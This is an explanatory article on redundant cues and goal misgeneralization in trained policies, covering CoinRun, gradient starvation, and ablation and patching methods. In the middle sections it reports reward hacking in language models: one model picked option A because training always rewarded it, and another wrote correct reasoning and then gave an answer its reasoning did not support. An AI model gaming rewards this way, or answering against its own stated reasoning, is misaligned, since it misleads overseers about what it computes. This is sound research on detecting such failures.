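# Redundant cues in trained policies: when two correlated features each suffice for the behaviour

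## What does it mean for a trained policy to track a cue?

In machine learning, a policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the policy (usually a neural network) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers usually want the policy to respond to a particular feature, but sometimes a second feature accompanies it in every training example. A policy can then earn the same reward by responding to the first feature, the second, or both. If it has learned to respond to both through separate routes, and either route is enough to produce the behaviour, the features are redundant cues. Redundant cues make it hard to tell what the policy responds to, because the obvious test is to remove one cue and see whether the behaviour changes, and it doesn't change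 while the other cue remains.

### The CoinRun experiment

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, next to the wall that ends the level. The researchers trained the agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on new ones where the coin was somewhere else but always within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they did get the coin, it was mostly because they ran into it on the way.

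An agent can often collect the moved coin just by bumping into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and in at least one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried another check by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed.

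"The end of the level" is still a loose description of these agents' goal. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it continued right and came out the other side. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the policy and the critic had generalized differently within the same network, with the policy tracking a direction and the critic a place.

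Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels, and tested every agent with the coin placed at random. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. Runs that ended without the coin became rarer as the share of random placements rose, and a large part of the improvement had already come at 2%. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, their agents went on to collect coins anywhere. Separating the coin from the end of the level at all during training seems to be what matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model's preferences between an agent's runs as an extra source of reward in a maze game where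 the target was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. This improved the agent's behaviour when the cheese was elsewhere, for most sizes of the region in which the cheese had moved about during training. It brought no improvement when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place.

Researchers now call this failure goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues first called it an "objective robustness failure", then adopted the current term from Shah and colleagues, who define it without referring to the network's internals. By their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. An agent that freezes when the coin moves has failed in a more ordinary way, because it no longer shows those capabilities. The reward function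 in the coin example is not at fault, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise condition under which training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so such a level gives no training signal against pursuing the proxy. Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, that returns run from 0 to 1, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short on the true one. This is because a policy that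 does badly only on distinguishing levels loses at most α on average, which is within the tolerance.

This proves that the bad policy can survive training, but not which of the surviving policies a given algorithm learns. The CoinRun result at 2% suggests that training can pick up quite a weak signal. In the original experiment α was zero, so there was no signal to pick up, a situation that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. The outcome then depends on luck and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* studied over 1,000 agents that had learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape and then had to choose between the two features. Retraining with only a different random seed could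 change the preference.

The coin has become a common example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the term. Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, with the correct answer always at option A. They then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. Some larger models trained on the same rewards still solved the problems.

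### Three senses of "tracks"

We need a few terms to say precisely what it means for the CoinRun agent to track the end of the level rather than the coin. A cue is a feature of the input that a policy could use to choose its action. The target is the cue that the designers meant the policy to follow, here the coin. A proxy is another cue that accompanied the target in training, such as the end wall. An intervention makes a cue present or absent and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. An action counterfactually depends on a cue if the action would have been different without the cue.

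In one sense, a policy tracks a cue if its behaviour varies with the cue. Moving the coin and making it invisible both test this. A policy might respond to the coin when no wall is in sight but not when the wall is there, so a claim about behaviour has to come with a list of the situations it covers.

"Tracks" can also mean that some part of the network detects the cue and the result feeds into the output. This can be true even when the behavioural claim is false. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a network trained on ordinary CoinRun, with a feature that responds to coins and raises the network's estimate of future reward. Other researchers later ran the same network on levels with the coin moved, and it ignored the coin and went right like the other agents. The two findings are consistent because the estimate of future reward does not choose the actions. But anyone who had used the coin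 detector to predict where the agent would go would have been wrong.

The multiple-choice models are a clearer case. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-3B often wrote reasoning that reached the correct number and then picked a wrong option, usually A. Mishra and colleagues found this in 66% of test problems when another language model judged the reasoning, and in 19% when they compared numbers. The true rate is unclear because the two measures differ so much, but for the same model trained on shuffled options they gave only 6% and zero. So a computation uses a cue only if the cue affects how it produces this particular output, and it is not enough for the cue to be represented somewhere along the way.

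In the remaining, historical sense, a policy tracks a cue if training gave the policy its present form because of that cue. Taken loosely, this is too easy to satisfy. Every reward in CoinRun came from touching the coin, so the coin helped to shape even an agent that runs straight past it. A more useful version of the claim is that a particular route through the network exists because responding to the cue was rewarded in training. Training history can affect behaviour in ways that the final training task would not suggest. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Preferences for features of the first object persisted after the second stage,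 even where the second object lacked those features. Where the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the preferences markedly.

For a policy with one cue and one route these senses agree, and nobody needs to say which one they mean.

### Six example policies

With two cues it is easy to write down policies for which the senses disagree. Let C = 1 if the agent sees a coin and C = 0 if it does not, and let W = 1 or W = 0 in the same way for the end wall. The policy has a single decision to make, whether to move right. Six policies are enough for all the worked examples that follow:

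- Coin-only moves right if C = 1, whatever W is.
- Wall-only moves right if W = 1, whatever C is.
- Either-cue moves right if C = 1 or W = 1. It has a coin detector and a wall detector side by side, and each can trigger the movement alone.
- Backup has the same two detectors, but when the coin detector fires it switches the wall detector off. The wall detector's activity is therefore W(1 − C), and the policy moves right if either detector is active.
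- Both-cues moves right only if C = 1 and W = 1.
- Summing moves right with probability (C + W)/2.

The table gives the probability that each policy moves right on each of the four possible inputs.

| Policy | C=0, W=0 | C=1, W=0 | C=0, W=1 | C=1, W=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall-only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-cue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both-cues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
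| Summing | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

These toy policies are heavily simplified. A real CoinRun agent runs right long before a coin or an end wall comes into view, and the experiment with the permeable wall suggests that its proxy was more a direction than an object. But the toy policies keep the feature that matters, which is that the coin and the wall always appear together in training. This means C = W, so only the outer two columns occur. All six policies behave identically in those columns, so they earn the same reward on every training level, and testing them on more levels of the same kind won't distinguish them.

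The middle columns separate most of them. Showing the policy a coin without a wall, and a wall without a coin, distinguishes five patterns of behaviour. Both inputs are needed, because hiding the coin, as Shah and colleagues did, corresponds roughly to C = 0 and W = 1, and wall-only, either-cue and backup policies all still move right on that input. The evidence against a working coin route in the CoinRun agents is that they ran past coins lying in the open.

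Either-cue and backup behave the same way on every input, so no choice of inputs will tell them apart. They differ only in their internal activity. When the coin and wall are both in view, both detectors are active in either-cue, but the wall detector is inactive in backup. Theories of causation call the first arrangement overdetermination and the second preemption. Recording from the wall detector while both cues are in view would immediately show which policy one has. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) analyses a real pair of this kind, a small recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs have the same probability distribution for every input at a chosen delay. At that delay, no number of input-output trials gives evidence about which network is which, but recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

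Recordings are this decisive only when we already know what to look for, as we do in the toy policies, where the detectors are labelled. Trained networks have no such labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested just two candidate algorithms against the activations of a small network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It found 159 different mappings that fitted perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

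But suppose the labels are known, and either-cue has a coin and a wall in front of it. It moves right. It would still have moved right if either the coin or the wall had been missing, but would have stayed put if both had been. Its action therefore does not counterfactually depend on either cue alone. Its computation uses both cues, and training rewarded it equally for following either. Backup passes and fails the same behavioural tests, but its wall detector was never active in training. Which cue does each policy track?

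## Why would training build a policy that uses both cues?

Training can produce an either-cue policy even though a wall detector adds nothing to the reward of an agent that already follows the coin. Training adjusts numerical weights, usually with some pressure to keep them small but no penalty on the number of detectors, so it can favour two small weights over one large one.

### Splitting the weight

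A linear model might score moving right as w₁C + w₂W, where C is the coin cue and W is the wall cue. In training C always equals W, and the score should be 1 when both cues are present, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Weight decay, a common addition to training, adds a penalty on squared weights. The best of these solutions is then the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂². Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives w₁² + (1 − w₁)², whose derivative, 4w₁ − 2, is zero at w₁ = ½, so each cue gets half the weight. The penalty is ½, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the coin or only the wall.

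Suppose instead that the proxy's signal is k times as strong, so the wall contributes k to the input and the coin contributes 1. The weights must now satisfy w₁ + kw₂ = 1. A unit of weight on the wall raises the score k times as much as a unit on the coin, so at the minimum w₂ is k times w₁. This gives w₁ = 1/(1 + k²) and w₂ = k/(1 + k²). The coin's share of the score is 1/(1 + k²), and the wall's is kw₂ = k²/(1 + k²).

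| k | Coin's share | Wall's share | Penalty with both cues | Penalty with the wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The coin always keeps some weight, but including it soon reduces the penalty very little. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, gives the same split even without a penalty if both weights start at zero. Each step changes w₂ by k times as much as w₁, so w₂ remains k times as large as w₁ until the error is gone.

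Equal weights don't determine which of the six example policies we get. If the score is the probability of moving right, the result is the summing policy. If the agent moves right whenever the score passes a threshold, a threshold of 0.4 gives the either-cue policy and 0.6 gives the both-cues policy. Training only produces scores of 0 and 1, so both thresholds lead to the same behaviour there. At k = 3, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 makes the agent act exactly like the wall-only policy, although the coin still contributes to its score.

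How the weight is split also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty is |w₁| + |w₂|, every split of a total weight of 1 between two identical cues gives a penalty of 1, including putting it all on one cue. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved that in linear regression any strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squares, gives identical predictors identical weights, while the absolute-value penalty leaves the split undetermined. They also proved that with a penalty that combines squares and absolute values, the gap between two weights of the same sign is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the predictors, so near-duplicates get nearly equal weights.

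A neural network can have an effective absolute-value penalty even when the designer penalizes squared weights. Suppose that each cue has its own route with two successive weights, a and b, so that the route's strength is a × b. For a given strength u, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and its value is then 2|u|. Penalizing the squared weights therefore amounts to penalizing the absolute strength of each route. If the cues are equally strong, the penalty is the same whether the policy uses one cue or both, and if k > 1, it is lowest when the policy uses the wall alone. The argument for an even split is therefore strong for a single layer of weights but much weaker for separate deep pathways.

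### How one cue can starve the other

Deep routes also learn at very different speeds. In the two-weight example, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight in its route, so a route that is already strong grows faster. If all four weights start at 0.1 and the wall's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, the coin supplies about 3% of the score by the time the score reaches 1, compared with 10% in the single-layer model. If the weights start at 0.01, the coin's share is about 0.15%. Even with equally strong cues, a route whose weights start twice as large as the other's ends up contributing four times as much, which is one way a random seed could decide between colour and shape.

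Learning nearly stops once the faster cue is enough to produce confident, correct answers. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for an example shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the score in favour of the correct class. This is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller. If the wall alone has brought m to 5, that example gives the network almost no signal for learning to use the coin, however useful the coin would have been.

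*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another, and shows that the more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. One of its experiments altered pictures of cats and dogs so that light intensity indicated the class. The network trained on them classified altered pictures perfectly but failed on ordinary ones, even though the training pictures still contained all the visual features that distinguish cats from dogs.

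Pezeshki and colleagues later formally defined starvation in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a linearized network with weight decay and two classes. They also trained a small network on two interleaved crescents of points. The network used only the horizontal position when a narrow straight gap separated the crescents, but used both coordinates when a slight shift closed the gap. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer all failed to make it use the second coordinate while the gap was there.

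Starvation is one explanation for a broader tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data where every feature was enough for perfect accuracy, but some features needed a more complicated decision boundary than others. Shuffling all the complex features across examples, so that they no longer carried information about the class, left the networks' AUC, a measure of how well their scores separate the classes, at a perfect 1.0. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. The networks therefore relied entirely on the simplest feature, as in the wall-only outcome, even when there were 249 complex features and a single simple one. Networks of the same kind could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple one was removed.

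*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains which features a network learns as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. Suppose a complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves half a bit per example. Using it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 2,000 examples. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut already predicts every label, the complex feature saves no bits, and no amount of further data of the same kind would justify adding it.

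Which cue is simpler also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages that put a handwritten digit next to a small photograph. A standard network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was no better than the chance level of 10%. Changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, could make the network rely more on either half. With enough training, though, the networks relied mainly on the simpler features.

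### Copies of a cue are not two cues

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, seems well suited to producing redundancy. In the linear model, applying dropout to the cues removes each with probability ½ and doubles any that remain, so the average input is unchanged. The expected squared error is then (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂², where the last two terms are again the squared-weight penalty. The best solution gives each cue a weight of ⅓ and has an error of ⅓, while the best one-cue solution has an error of ½. Similarly, if dropout is applied to the either-cue policy's two detectors, it switches off both a quarter of the time, whereas it would switch off a single detector half the time.

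Experiments have found more redundancy inside networks trained with dropout. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), dropout significantly increased the redundancy of hidden layers in networks that computed logic gates. But it also made the networks more likely to discard irrelevant input. When the task was to copy one part of the input, information about the other part declined. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an exploratory experiment with small networks, each trained on three parity problems. More dropout steadily reduced the effective number of features in a hidden layer, by up to 50%, and accuracy fell as well. The proposed explanation is that redundant copies of the important features take up room that other features would have used, which is consistent with the finding that narrow networks lost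 the most.

Training with dropout favours networks that spread a signal over many hidden units, but a network can do this with the one signal it already has. A policy with ten copies of a wall detector is protected against losing one of them, but it still relies only on the wall. This is probably why dropout did not lead the network to use the second coordinate in the crescent experiment.

A change to the loss did bring in a second cue. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared output score, which keeps the network from becoming extremely confident because of one feature. They tested it on handwritten digits, with low digits in one class and high digits in the other. The digits' colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the new penalty gave 68.4%,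 close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. (Random errors in the labels limited any shape-based rule to 75%.)

The improved network still used colour. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both followed it. The improved network was less confident in those answers than the ordinary network, which was completely confident. When a digit was visible, its shape usually outweighed the colour in the improved network's answers. This is good evidence that the improved network uses both cues, although the researchers had access to the test conditions when they chose every method's settings.

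### Encoded features and used features

The tests so far measure whether a cue affects the output. A network can also encode a cue without acting on it, like the CoinRun network that detected coins but ran past them. Researchers usually check for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the cue from the network's internal activity.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson used a related method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took image classifiers that relied on misleading features such as the background, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of images in which the misleading correlation was weak or absent. This matched or beat the best existing methods on popular benchmarks. The frozen layers must therefore have already encoded the intended features, even where the misleading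 features were much simpler and, in some cases, where no training example separated the two. For large models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the retraining took minutes on one graphics processor.

The same researchers then applied the method to networks trained with group DRO, which minimizes the error on whichever group of examples the network handles worst. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the retrained networks did about as well whether their features came from group DRO or from ordinary training. Most of group DRO's advantage had come from weighting features better in the last layer rather than from learning better features.

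In the toy model, a hidden layer has a coin unit and a wall unit, the last layer gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent moves right if the score is above 0.5. A coin alone scores 0.1, so the agent stays put, and the coin doesn't change the action on any of the four possible inputs. Retraining the last layer until the weights are 1 and 0 makes the agent follow the coin and ignore the wall, although the coin unit has not changed.

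The original agent had a coin detector, but its connection to the action was too weak to matter until retraining strengthened it. Successful retraining therefore shows that a feature is available in a convenient form, but the feature's weight in the original output could have been large, tiny or zero. Similarly, the multiple-choice models that worked out the correct number and then answered A had computed something that didn't determine their answer.

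Networks don't always encode the target well enough to recover it. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one, where noise is the part of the label that a feature cannot predict. Neither cue was noisy in CoinRun training, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the network learned the intended one well. If the network encodes the target only faintly, the last layer also has to amplify it a lot.

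The balance between the two cues can shift during training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) separates the units that carry the misleading feature from those that carry the intended one. When the misleading correlation was strong, the units for the misleading feature kept a large total weight even after long training, alongside those for the intended feature. When the correlation was weaker, the misleading feature's units lost weight as the network learned the intended feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) produces a series of networks with a training procedure designed to draw out more varied features. Probes recovered the photographic content of the images much better from the middle layers of later networks than from those of early ones. The training method, as well as the data, therefore affects how much a network encodes about a neglected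 cue.

### Two cues under reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but some recent experiments train agents by reward. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, the goal's colour and shape always appeared together during training, and the agents generally learned something about both. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

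Brown and Young explain these preferences with a model that adds up the values of an object's features and simulates how reward would change each one. When these values start at zero, a feature gains value roughly in proportion to the square of its strength, as in the k² calculation. We can calculate from their fitted numbers that a red cross should get about 33% of its value from its colour and 67% from its shape, while a black cross should get only about 13% from its colour. The maze walls were also black, which may have made black less useful for finding the goal.

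The model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. Excluding near ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 79% or 88% of comparisons, depending on how runs that reached neither object were counted. The model fits behaviour well, but this doesn't show that colour and shape have separate pathways in the network.

They also saw an effect much like starvation in agents trained on two goals in turn. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the second goal's other feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. The same thing happens in the linear model. Once the coin has a weight of 1, the error is zero, so a wall added afterwards gets no weight. The effect seems modest overall, however, because a version of their model that ignored training order fitted almost as well.

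Language models that use tools can also pick up a second cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, then tested the model on mathematics problems with the tag. On an easy set of school problems, a tag that looked like a web index reference raised the share of problems on which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. In a model trained without the tags, the same tag changed that share by less than two percentage points.

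The model still didn't search on most of the tagged mathematics problems, so the content of the question presumably still mattered. With a tag this simple, pure starvation would have left the model relying on the tag alone. One plausible reason this didn't happen is that the model could already tell factual questions from mathematical ones before this training began.

Two other results suggest when a policy will learn to use a second cue. Code-like tags on the mathematics problems caused little unnecessary use of code. During training, accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but had hardly changed on the mathematics, so there was little successful behaviour for the policy to associate with a tag. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so it also seems to help if the tag already suggests the tool. Each condition was trained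 only once.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably one tag went with the factual questions. The tag raised searches on harder mathematics problems by 21.7 points when the correlation was perfect and by 11.7 points at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. The reward depended only on the final answer, and an unnecessary search often doesn't harm the answer. The effect almost disappeared once they added a penalty for tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary.

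### Choosing levels that separate the cues

The natural remedy in games is to include distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy lowers reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many are needed by training agents in three grid worlds. In one, cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in ordinary levels but plentiful in distinguishing ones, so an agent that pursued keys as a goal would waste time collecting them.

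When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy unless about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish world, 1% was enough. The 2% that largely fixed CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The alternative is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. Minimax regret training minimises the policy's worst regret over all levels. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing, and a proxy-following policy gets a return of 0 in them when the best possible is 1. Its average return falls by only 0.01, but its worst regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret training removes the problem in the ideal case. Since the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them and has zero regret.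 Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mixture of levels.

Practical methods approximate this by storing levels with high estimated regret and training on them repeatedly. In the corner world, every such method tested worked with 1% distinguishing levels. The most effective one also made random edits to stored levels and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. It could even work with none at the start, if the edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

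Exact regret is rarely available, though. When the researchers estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past successes, the same editing method did worse than random levels in the key world. High returns were hard to reach by chance in that world's distinguishing levels, so the estimate understated the agent's regret in them.

Even the ideal guarantee concerns only return, so a policy can meet it and still keep the proxy route. A mouse that goes to the cheese whenever there is some, and to the corner only when there is none, has zero regret in every level that contains cheese, so training on those levels would not select against the corner behaviour.

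## Why does removing one cue at a time miss redundancy?

Training can leave a second route in place without lowering reward, so we need an experiment to find it. We can remove a cue, as in the usual test, or add one. The six example policies show what each experiment can and cannot detect.

### Removing, adding and freezing

The table gives the change in the probability of moving right. Removals start from an input with both a coin and a wall, and additions start from an input with neither.

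| Policy | Remove coin | Remove wall | Add coin | Add wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wall-only | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Either-cue | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Both-cues | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summing | −½ | −½ | +½ | +½ |

Removing a cue tests whether the policy needs it given the rest of the input, while adding a cue tests whether it is sufficient when the other is absent. Someone who only removed cues one at a time would conclude that the either-cue policy ignores both the coin and the wall, although it never moves without at least one of them. Only adding cues would lead to the same mistake about the both-cues policy. The two tests agree for the other policies, which use a single cue or sum the two, so testing only policies like those would not reveal the problem.

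With more than two cues, testing both the removal and the addition of single cues can still miss redundancy. Take a policy that moves right if at least two of three cues are present. If all three are present, removing one leaves two, so the policy still moves right. Adding one cue to an empty scene isn't enough to make it move right. The behaviour changes only under a joint intervention, which alters two cues at once.

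Either-cue and backup have identical rows, so telling them apart requires an intervention inside the policy. One can record the wall detector's activity while the policy sees both cues, then remove the coin while freezing the wall detector at the recorded value. In either-cue that value is 1, so the policy keeps moving. In backup it is 0, because the coin detector had switched the wall detector off. Freezing it at 0 keeps it from taking over when the coin disappears, so the policy stops. Backup's action therefore depended on the coin, through the route that was operating at the time. Some formal definitions of an actual cause use this kind of test.

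Freezing still shows no dependence on either cue in the either-cue policy. To make that policy stop, we would have to effectively remove both cues, by removing the coin and holding the wall detector at 0 instead of the value it had when both cues were in view.

### Mueller's argument about single ablations

Interpretability researchers mostly remove a network's internal components instead of cues. An ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to an average, while patching replaces it with the activation from a different input. Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these methods systematically miss redundant causes.

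The methods rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard problem case for this theory, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the theory implies that neither rock broke it. Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but all the neurons in a network layer act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects. Mueller also points out that engineers can prune networks, or distil them into smaller ones, with little loss of performance. He concludes that ablation studies probably find a smaller share of the relevant components than people expect, and that nobody knows what kinds of component are missing.

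In Mueller's main example, two neurons feed a third whose output levels off. Suppose the third neuron's output is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is −5 plus 10 for each active input neuron. With both inputs active, the output is almost exactly 1. Silencing one input lowers it only to 0.993, but silencing both lowers it to 0.007. The two input neurons may detect different things. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, with both making the model more likely to name a country. They would look redundant on a narrow set of questions, so Mueller recommends varied test data.

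He also recommends intervening in both directions, by silencing a component when it is active and forcing it on when it is inactive. A component counts as a cause if silencing it weakens the behaviour or forcing it on produces the behaviour. Under this rule, both detectors count as causes in the either-cue policy. Both also count as causes in the backup policy, even though its wall detector is silent whenever the coin is in view. The rule therefore identifies components that could produce the behaviour without showing which one did.

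Mueller argues that the components a method misses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, ablation studies will keep overlooking the same kinds. This is his reply to the objection that missing a few components matters little when there are so many to search. He gives no evidence that redundancy varies in this way, but the reply is convincing when the question is which of two cues a policy uses, because the missed component could encode one of them.

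Another objection is that networks are continuous, so removing one of several contributors should make a small difference that a sensitive measurement would find. Mueller answers that the difference can be very small when the output levels off, and that researchers usually discard components with effects below some threshold, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that have to choose between what a picture shows and what they already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) together changed some of the answers. In 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one head left the answer unchanged, yet individual ablations still lowered the score margin behind the answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Recording only the answers would have missed most of the effect, but the margins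 revealed it. This looks more like contributions adding up to pass a threshold than like two cues that each suffice alone. The pattern was weaker in PaliGemma 3B, where only 35.3% of the changed answers resisted every single-head ablation and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually have additive effects. His argument proves that single ablations can miss redundant causes completely. How often they do depends on how often separate contributions saturate a later component.

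### Patching in both directions

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to run the two tests with pairs of prompts, for example "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Noising runs the clean prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the model no longer answers "Rome", that component was necessary. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with one component's clean activation and tests whether this is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. When a later component needs both of two inputs, noising either one has an effect but denoising just one does not. When either input is enough, noising just one has no effect, but denoising either one does.

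Denoising reveals redundancy only if the corrupted input lacks both cues. Suppose a designer makes corrupted inputs by deleting only the coin. The either-cue policy still moves right because the wall is there, so denoising has no lost behaviour to restore. To remove both cues, the designer must either already suspect that the wall matters or change so much of the input that this removes the wall as well.

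Copying an activation can also give a different result from forcing a component on, as the next table shows for the two policies whose behaviour looks the same.

| Starting input | Intervention | Either-cue | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Silence the coin detector | Moves | Moves |
| Both cues | Silence the coin detector and freeze the wall detector | Moves | Stops |
| Neither cue | Copy in the wall detector's activation from an input with both cues | Moves | Stays put |
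| Neither cue | Force the wall detector on | Moves | Moves |

In the backup case, copying the wall detector's activation from the clean run fails because the detector was off in that run. Denoising shows only what a component contributed on the clean input, so a researcher who used no other method would miss the wall route. Forcing a component on shows what it could contribute.

Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe, changes only the signal from one component to another. In the backup case, we could replace the coin detector's signal to the movement decision but leave its signal to the wall detector unchanged. The wall detector would then stay off and the policy would stop, as in the freezing test.

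In the example policy, removing the coin detector changes nothing because the backup takes over completely, so an ordinary ablation misses the active cause as well as the suppressed one. Mueller suggests that when one cause suppresses another, an ablation will find the active cause and miss only the suppressed one, which holds if the backup is only partial. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, backup components in language models compensated for about 0.7 of the original effect in one study, leaving about 0.3 for an ablation to detect.

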